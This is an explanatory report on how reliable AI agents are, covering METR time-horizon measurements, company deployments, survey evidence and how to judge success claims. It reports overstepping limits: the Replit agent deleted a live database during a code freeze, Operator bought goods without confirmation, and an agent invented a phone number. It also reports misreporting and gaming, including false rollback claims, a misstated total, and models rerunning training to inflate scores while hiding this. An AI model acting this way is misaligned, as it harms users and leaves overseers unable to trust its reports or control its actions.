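| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's prediction | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
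| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

The prediction is too high for all three models. It is fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far too high for GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models in their paper, whereas Ord's model makes them about three times shorter. Agents therefore failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

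Some of the gap may come from METR's method. Its curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which flatten it and lower the 80% horizon. When METR tried other reasonable curves in March 2026, recent models' 80% horizons rose by up to 100% and their 50% horizons fell by up to 35%. Changes that large could close the gap for GPT-5, so the comparison is evidence against a constant rate but doesn't rule it out.

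Ord gave up the model in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task, and found that the rate fell for every AI model. Ord accepts this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the failure rate falls, agents do better on very long tasks than his first model implied, and worse on short ones.

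However, METR's curves can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose agents fail at a constant rate on every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and half have one of ten hours. Among tasks that take an hour or more, nearly all the successes will be on the easier kind. The combined curve flattens out, as if the failure rate fell after the first hour. Ord had pointed this out in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves are compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task, as long as tasks differ enough in difficulty.

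Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete an equally tricky two-hour task once. If the rate falls as the agent works, it should be more likely to complete the two-hour task. Zhao found the opposite for five leading models in METR's original data, where two successes on a shorter task were more likely than one success on a task twice as long. For METR's newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Even the clearer result from the original data may only reflect that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

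This uncertainty matters most to anyone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time. If the failure rate is constant, METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of four minutes. With the same estimate and a typical setting for these models, Hamilton's curve gives about 15 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. According to a January 2026 note by one of the original paper's main authors, measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks at each length (METR, 2026). Almost all of the tasks would have to be free of faults, because no agent could reach 99% if 2% were broken.

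### Objections to the time horizon

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A program can grade them, they involve nobody else, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

METR agrees that agents do worse on messy tasks, but found that their performance was improving about as fast on these as on clean ones. It also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks doesn't show how well an agent can click through a travel site.

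There were also only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, and the best models' horizons lay in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of the roughly six lasting two to four, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise the model's score considerably, perhaps without meaning to.

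METR researchers replied to the post by saying that other curves produce the same long-run trend, but one of them put the small number of tasks near the top of his list of the measure's limitations. The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

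The human times are open to question too. Witkin objects that METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR offered bonuses for speed, but he thinks they were too uncertain to outweigh the hourly pay. More seriously, when METR tested tasks from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio applied throughout, a five-hour task credited to Claude Opus 4.5 would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

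METR accepts much of this, and describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It argues that the trend matters more than any single value, because overestimating every task's length by a factor of five wouldn't change how fast horizons double. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform, since experts may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make progress look faster than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

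Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers, because METR drew most of its tasks from a larger collection, about a third of which has public solutions. When METR later checked this by leaving out its public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, so memorized answers probably didn't inflate the 2025 results much.

Another complaint was that METR used a simple scaffold while programmers were using Claude Code and Codex. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 post, originally claimed that METR had never tested these products. Its authors withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out that METR had tested them and found no significant difference.

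The objections make the horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes too unreliable to plan a project around. But they don't explain the fivefold increase during 2025, because METR tested the February and November models on the same tasks and used the same human completion times.

### Time horizons in 2026 and what is left of the argument

By March 2026, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents new METR measurements that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling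 roughly every 3.6 months.

The skeptics' arithmetic was correct, but it supports a pessimistic forecast only if error rates stay the same. Under Ord's first model, the rise in the time horizon from one hour to 40 hours means that failures per minute of human work fell about fortyfold in less than two years. This figure is rough because METR changed its tasks during that period. Better models made fewer mistakes and recovered from more of them.

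Only the part of the argument about high reliability still holds. An agent's 99% horizon is a small fraction of its 50% horizon, whichever curve is right. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate and about two minutes on Hamilton's curve. A company can give such an agent a week's programming if someone can test the result and start again when it fails, but it can't yet assume that the agent will get a week's work right unchecked.

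Marcus's argument from understanding is harder to judge. Systems built on language models have come much further than he expected on tasks with checkable results, but they have done worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for its employees.

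These failures could come from a lack of understanding, or the models may have had less useful practice at judgment. Developers train models largely by rewarding results that a program can check, and judgment is difficult to check that way.

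## Agents in companies: deployments, reversals and accidents

Companies that used agents every day in 2025 mostly avoided the problem of long tasks by assigning short ones with a fixed outline, and they had an employee check the results. These agents did useful work, but they were far more limited than the "virtual collaborators" Amodei had described in January.

### Short jobs and human checks

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe such systems in detail in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They kept the 86 survey responses about agents in regular use or in a pilot, a limited trial with real users. The survey's questions were optional, so the number of answers varies from result to result.

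| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The team built the agent to raise productivity | 80% | 66 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent may take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |
| The main users are the company's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 |

One interviewed team built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The agent works out how to do each step but can't change the plan. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow of this kind. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.

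Reliability was the developers' biggest problem. Core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, was the top priority for 38% of them, while 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. A better model didn't always help, because teams had fitted their prompts and tests to one model's behavior. Some kept an old model running because a newer one broke the agent's workflow.

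Frequent checks can greatly reduce the work an agent has to repeat after mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a job takes 20 steps, and a reviewer catches every mistake and sends the work back. If the reviewer checks only at the end, 36% of attempts pass, so the agent takes about 56 steps on average per finished job. If the reviewer checks after every five steps, 77% of these stretches pass, and the agent repeats only five steps when one fails. It then takes about 26 steps per job, and the reviewer has less than half as much to read. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, and each interruption takes up their time.

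Companies also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that helped engineers investigate faults could read the company's systems but not change them, so its mistakes produced wrong bug reports and wasted some of the engineers' time.

These results don't give a failure rate, because a team that built an agent, found it useless and dropped it before the survey would not be among the 86. If a thousand companies had tried agents, a survey of those still using them could look the same whether ten or 900 had given up. Of the respondents who had compared their agent with other ways of doing the job, 83% preferred the agent, but people who preferred the alternative would probably not have deployed an agent.

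The researchers also recruited many of their participants through their own professional networks and events for agent developers. They describe their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That caution is justified because, even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share relying on human checks would run from about 55% to 88% with only 31 answers.

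### Gartner's 40% and "agent washing"

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of their "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, according to Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled*.

Gartner's release for this forecast cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about investment in agents. About 61% said their organizations had put at least some money into agents, and the rest had invested nothing, were waiting or weren't sure. Those answers can't support a prediction of how many projects companies will cancel over the following three years. Gartner didn't count failed projects, though people often quote the forecast as if it had.

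Cancellation is also a poor measure of whether an agent works. A company may cancel a working agent because it has found a cheaper one, or keep a useless one because nobody wants to admit the mistake. It's hard to say whether 40% is high without knowing what share of ordinary software projects companies cancel.

The National CIO Review exaggerated Gartner's forecast in its headline, *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027*, by changing "over 40%" to "most" and "canceled" to "fail". Gartner also expected agents to make at least 15% of daily work decisions by 2028, according to the same article. The two forecasts are compatible, since companies can cancel many agent projects while starting even more.

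Gartner also accused many vendors of "agent washing", or relabeling older products as agents. These products included chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes). The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled* reports Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Gartner's release doesn't name the 130 or explain how it tested them, so outsiders can't check the number. Gartner also sells advice on choosing technology, which is worth more when the market is confusing.

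The charge is still plausible, and it weakens Gartner's own forecast as evidence about agents. If a company buys a relabeled chatbot and later cancels the project, the cancellation counts against agents even though the company never had one.

### The 95% that got "zero return"

MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide* in July 2025. The report's summary states that 95% of organizations are getting "zero return" on their investments in generative AI.

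Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a different claim from the report, that 5% of integrated AI pilots are producing millions in value while the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. The two claims are easy to confuse, but counting pilots can give a very different result from counting organizations. A company with 20 pilots, one of which earns millions, has a 95% pilot failure rate but counts as a successful organization.

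Both claims are about generative AI as a whole, including chatbots and writing assistants, so neither gives a failure rate for agents. A measurable effect on profit and loss is also a demanding standard. If a company with annual costs of $500 million saves $200,000 with an agent, its costs fall by 0.04%, which is too little to detect in its accounts. If an agent saves employees an hour a day and they spend it on other useful work, costs don't fall. Some companies never measure the effect. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39% had compared their deployed agent with people or ordinary software.

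The 95% figure also leaves out employees' own use of chatbots. Fortune (2025) reports from the same study that workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, although only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Pan and colleagues describe the study as one of business executives' views and list it as preliminary findings. Executives are better placed to know whether a project earned money than whether the software worked.

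*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey from that spring in which one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. This success rate is higher than MIT NANDA's, probably largely because the two studies define failure differently. A project that earned $2 million after its sponsors promised $3 million would count as a failure under IBM's definition but not under MIT NANDA's.

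### Klarna: a success and a reversal

In 2024, as it prepared to go public, the Swedish "buy now, pay later" company Klarna introduced an AI customer-service agent, laid off workers and paused hiring, CX Dive reports. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, and Klarna began recruiting again.

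Klarna kept the agent, however. Later that month, Siemiatkowski said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* by March (2025). A Klarna spokesperson had told CX Dive in May that the agent handled two thirds of all customer inquiries and that, since its launch, response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%.

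These are Klarna's own numbers, and the number of inquiries is a poor measure of the amount of work. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive. If the agent took two thirds of the inquiries, at three minutes each, and people took the other third, at fifteen minutes each, the agent would handle 67% of the inquiries but only 29% of the work. Such a split would also explain why Klarna could report that customers were as satisfied with the agent as with people, while Leggett described complaints about generic answers to complicated questions.

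Klarna's accounts are consistent with a $60 million saving. The company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, but it had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Many other things can change the cost per user, however.

Klarna's agent was therefore probably a success with simple inquiries. What Klarna reversed was its decision to cut back on people for the rest.

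### Commonwealth Bank and the nine calls a day

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that sorts incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

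The bank reversed the job cuts on August 21. It said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant, the Cootamundra Herald reports. It apologized to the workers and let them choose whether to stay, move to another position or leave voluntarily. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarizes a report in the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

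Even if the bank's figure was right, it didn't support the cuts. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. If answering calls was their main job, each call would have had to take about 50 minutes to fill a shift. The total number of calls could also have risen for other reasons, even if the bot removed 2,000 a week.

This was a planning mistake, and the bank's statement contains no evidence that the bot sorted calls badly. A bot that only sorts calls is barely an agent, so the case is better evidence about managers' expectations of AI than about agents' reliability.

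### Replit: a deleted database

Also in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He was "vibe coding", or describing what he wanted in ordinary language and leaving the code to the agent. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's production (live) database, which contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

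Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to make no changes. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent's database queries returned no results, and it then ran commands that destroyed the data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked".

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier one was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He told Fortune (2025) that in future he would challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

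The agent's explanation of its own behavior deserves little trust either, because language models can produce a plausible confession without any access to the cause of a mistake. The agent wrote "I destroyed months of work in seconds" about a project that was nine days old. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained the false claim about the rollback more usefully, saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" (quoted by TechTarget).

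Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production, made restoring easier, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. It also planned to compensate Lemkin, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. By 2026, customers could restore a production database to any point in the previous 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery* page.

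The separate databases were the most important change. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. He also hadn't known that the version he was testing and the live version shared one database. With two databases, an agent that ignored the same eleven warnings would have deleted only test data, so Replit could limit the harm without making the model follow instructions more reliably. SaaStr still complained that the planning mode wouldn't enforce a true freeze.

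### Operator: a dozen eggs for $31.43

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested Operator soon after its release. The NZ Herald republished his account. He asked the agent to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", gave it his address and logged it into his grocery-delivery accounts, where he had saved his credit cards.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip, a priority fee and other charges brought the total to $31.43. It then reported the total as $19.68.

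Fowler had asked Operator to search, and OpenAI's rules required it to get his confirmation before buying anything. He got the eggs, and his account mentions no refund. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company promised to tighten its confirmation requirements and to get better at detecting ambiguous requests.

The same week, Operator booked Fowler a restaurant table and changed a privacy setting on Facebook. While looking for a cheaper internet plan, it misread a $13 discount as a price of $13 a month. When he asked for the full cost, it gave the right total and found in the fine print that the price would later rise.

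Before releasing Operator, OpenAI measured how often such failures happen. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the model, without safeguards, on 100 tasks like those the company expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, and five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the finished product asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

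OpenAI's own test implied that Operator would skip about one necessary confirmation in twelve, so Fowler's accident shouldn't have surprised the company. OpenAI repeated the test on later agents.

| Agent | Asked when confirmation was needed | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | not given |
| Operator with the o3 model, May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% |

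The May figures come from OpenAI (2025) and the July figures from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The overall rate hardly changed, though OpenAI notes that flaws in the test made the July figure too low. The 100% rate for purchases is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many purchases it tested. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over their 20 categories, about 30 were purchases, and an agent that skipped one confirmation in ten would have about a 4% chance of passing all of them.

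### What an accident can prove

A single accident proves that a failure is possible and shows how bad it can be. Fowler's purchase showed that Operator did not always ask before buying, and Lemkin's loss showed that an instruction in capital letters does not reliably protect a database. Knowing this helps a company decide what an agent may access, even if the failure is rare.

Accidents alone don't show how often agents fail, because a failure rate also depends on the number of runs. The deletion Lemkin reported could have been one such failure in a thousand Replit projects or one in a million. News stories overrepresent failures, as users' complaints do, but many companies prefer not to publicize their accidents.

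OpenAI's test results allow a rough estimate of how often Operator's serious mistakes go uncaught. If 5% of tasks involve a serious mistake, the agent skips 8% of confirmations, and users catch every mistake when it does ask, then about four tasks in a thousand end in a serious mistake. The test included only five serious mistakes, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that. At the estimated rate, someone who gives the agent three tasks a day would have one about every twelve weeks. A service handling a million tasks a day would produce about 4,000 such mistakes daily, enough for alarming stories to appear regularly even though the agent avoids serious mistakes in 99.6% of tasks.

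### Adoption and returns by late 2026

Gartner (2025) forecast in August 2025 that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The forecast is about what software companies put in their products, not whether customers use or benefit from it. Gartner itself has complained about chatbots relabeled as agents, so any count of products that advertise agents also needs some skepticism.

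The clearest growth has been in programming. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI was generating 70% to 90% of the company's code by March 2026, and reported in an October securities filing that the share for September was above 90%. But Fortune argued, after problems at Amazon, that large companies with old, complicated systems may find such gains harder to repeat, because a single bad update can affect millions of customers. The returns are less clear than the adoption, since the firms that Chen and Stratton tracked wrote more code without completing significantly more planned work.

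Companies are also giving agents the kind of job that Operator got wrong. Klarna's November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), announces a waiting list for an assistant that finds products and buys them for the user. Customers don't pay until the goods arrive, which gives them a chance to notice a mistaken order first.

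## How to weigh a report that an agent succeeded

Anyone choosing an agent in 2025 had to rely largely on other people's reports, such as a maker's video, a benchmark score or Klarna's figures for its customer-service agent. The same eight questions apply to every such report. It's best to ask the questions in order, because a run's logs are of little use until you know what the company says the run achieved.

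### Eight questions

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of good answers. The researchers had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, and the researchers reported the run in unusual detail.

1. What exactly is the claim? It should name the agent's version, the task, the conditions and what counts as done. The researchers claimed that the agent could get a simple app published, not that it could write a good one. They contrast this with a C compiler (a program that turns code in the language C into machine instructions) that Anthropic built with Claude agents. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standard. The two sides were judging different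 claims.

2. Who chose the task, and when? The researchers chose it before the run. If they had picked it afterward from a dozen finished jobs, the success would mean much less.

3. How many attempts did they make? They made one, after two dry runs that stopped short of submitting anything to Apple. They used the dry runs to fix faults in the setup, so a customer should expect some failed starts too.

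4. What help did people and the scaffold give? People stepped in five times. The researchers blame the agent for only one of these, when it couldn't find login details they had given it. They put the rest down to Apple's rules and a crash in the scaffold, and admit that excusing the crash was a judgment call. A customer would have had to restart the agent either way.

5. Who judged the result, and by what standard? Apple's reviewers did, and they had no stake in the experiment. But they approved an app with a sound switch that does nothing, so publication is a weak test of quality. Outside evaluators can also have ties to the developer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary. METR disclosed this at the top. It also warned that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily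 on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

6. What did it cost? The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking Apple's review queue for ten days. Setting up the experiment took another eight hours of human work. Cost also affects how well an agent does, so in its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows performance at several levels of reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

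7. Can outsiders inspect the logs and the output? The researchers released the full logs. In them they had found that when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking. Neither Apple's approval nor a success rate would have revealed this.

8. Has anyone repeated it? The researchers treat the run as a single data point and concede that such experiments are hard to reproduce. With the logs, other people can check the analysis, but they can't work out how often the agent would succeed.

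The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent could do this job in 2026, but only weak evidence of how the next attempt would go.

### What one success is worth

Suppose a reader knows that an agent succeeds either 90% or 15% of the time on some kind of task, and thinks the two equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence from the 90% agent) / (chance of it from the 15% agent).

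A maker who gets ten tries can usually film a success with either agent, so the film multiplies the odds by only 1.25. If the maker instead announces a task in advance, tries it once and reports the result either way, a success multiplies the odds by six.

| Evidence | Chance from the 90% agent | Chance from the 15% agent | Probability that it is the 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success picked from ten tries | over 99% | 80% | 55% |
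| One success, announced in advance | 90% | 15% | 86% |
| Three straight successes, announced in advance | 73% | 0.3% | over 99% |
| One failure, announced in advance | 10% | 85% | 11% |

Readers often don't know whether a success is the only attempt or the best of ten. If the two cases are equally likely, and the maker publishes nothing when every attempt fails, a reported success raises the probability that the agent is the more reliable one from 50% to about 67%. The full count would be far more informative. If the maker reported one success in ten tries, readers could be almost certain that the agent was the one that succeeds 15% of the time.

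The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting odds. A reader who initially sees only a 10% chance that this is the 90% agent will raise that chance to 40% after it succeeds in an attempt announced in advance. Two people with different starting odds can therefore reason correctly from the same honest report and still disagree about the agent.

### What small samples allow

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate f that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence solves (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives

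f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 runs, f is 14%. The office manager with a thousand orders a month could watch an agent place 20 perfect orders and still get up to 140 wrong ones a month. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, she would need 299 runs without a failure, or 473 with one. To show that it is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Such tests are affordable for short orders but not for long projects. At $1,000 a run, 299 attempts at publishing an app would cost $299,000. This is one reason evidence about long tasks often consists of a single impressive run.

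The formula also applies only if the runs are a fair sample of the work. Twenty successful orders for printer paper don't show how the agent would handle an order for a desk whose three parts come from two suppliers.

Small differences between agents' scores deserve the same caution. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better. If two equally good models each answered their own set of 100 such questions, their scores would differ by at least four points almost half the time.

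Small samples also limit what reports of failure can show. Answer.AI gave Devin 20 jobs and it succeeded at three, which puts the confidence interval for its success rate at about 3% to 38%. That is enough to reject Devin for anyone who needs it to succeed half the time, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of one in three.

The eight questions apply to critics too, though with critics the question about help is often whether the agent got too little. An evaluator can make an agent look bad by leaving out software it needs or stopping it too early, as happened in the first tests on the Remote Labor Index. A critic may also have a position to defend. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that its researchers are known for a particular view of AI progress, which could influence their research. They recruited collaborators who don't all share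 that view, published the resulting disagreements and called their findings tentative because the sample was small. Readers should expect the same of a company that reports a success.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Many reports of success start with the agent's own statement that the job went well, but agents usually write something similar when it went badly.

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, always reports success when it succeeds, and also reports success after 90% of its failures. A report of success then raises the probability that it succeeded from 60% to only 62.5%. But if it reports failure, the user can be sure it failed, because it never reports failure after succeeding. In general, an agent's report of failure is stronger evidence than its report of success.

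An agent may report a false success because it never noticed its mistake. It may also leave out something it did notice. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case from a test that Epoch AI published in October. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. Their results were compared with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

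Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. When the models struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

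Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence might therefore have found nothing false. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the transcripts, where the models had written that the reruns would inflate their scores.

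Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The evidence also comes from one hard task, and an agent that completes its work easily has fewer failures to hide. But the models were among the strongest of 2026, and their self-reports still weren't trustworthy. The agents of 2025 often failed in simpler ways. Operator, for example, misreported the total for Fowler's eggs. The card statement was the best evidence in that case because Operator didn't write it.

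### How much developers disclosed

For most agents on sale in 2025, a customer could not have answered the eight questions from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It covered general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT agent, Claude Code and Manus, and left out narrower products such as GitHub Copilot.

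| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results found | 25 |
| No information on outside testing found | 23 |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight, and Manus had one. Business products had the most gaps, with 66% of their entries missing, although businesses are more likely than private users to let an agent work on its own.

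These figures cover only what developers published, and a developer may have tested its agent thoroughly but shown the results only to customers. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments, so some gaps may be mistakes that nobody corrected. They also didn't test the agents, so a company open enough to have a full entry in the index could still have an unreliable agent.

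### Proposed standards

*Audit Cards* (2025), which came out before most of these agents, recommends that every evaluation report state who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Most reports at the time left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks for language models and agents, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results.

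The Princeton group that studied agent reliability replied in March with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It praised the draft's structure but objected to its focus on capability. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the group wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement. It also wanted evaluators to report how much results vary on each task, how the agent copes with reworded instructions, how bad the worst failures are, and whether a result supports using the agent unsupervised or with a person checking its work.

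The group was recommending its own methods, but the case for repetition doesn't depend on them. It usually asks for only five runs per task. Five straight successes on one task are still compatible with a 45% failure rate, so the results are informative only when evaluators combine them across many tasks.

The group also supported the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. It had found the incorrect charges and refunds in its customer-service tests by reading transcripts, and accuracy scores alone would not have revealed them.

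Progress since then has been slow for agents in particular. In July 2026, a network of government institutes from ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union, completed a guide to automated evaluation. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to document every change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. But the network left agents out of scope and referred readers to other work, including NIST's draft and the Princeton study. NIST listed several newer documents in early December but no final version of the January draft. One of them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), seeks comments until February 2027 on a guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current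 term for AI.)

### Cost, trade secrets and a minimum

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. The logs of a long job can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and may contain customers' data. Prompts and scaffolds can take months to develop, and a competitor could copy them. Publishing test tasks also risks contamination. ISED accepts contamination and the risk of helping people misuse a model as reasons to withhold details, and suggests giving some of them only to governments or other trusted parties.

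None of these reasons applies to the number of attempts. A rival can't rebuild an agent just by knowing that it succeeded in 12 of 40 runs. Nate's founder allegedly called the company's automation rate a trade secret, though it was the figure his investors most needed.

A reasonable minimum fits on one page:

- the claim, with the agent's version and the date
- who chose the tasks, and whether they did so before the runs
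- the number of runs, including rehearsals, and the number of successes
- every human intervention, and any preparation specific to the task
- the grader and its rule for success
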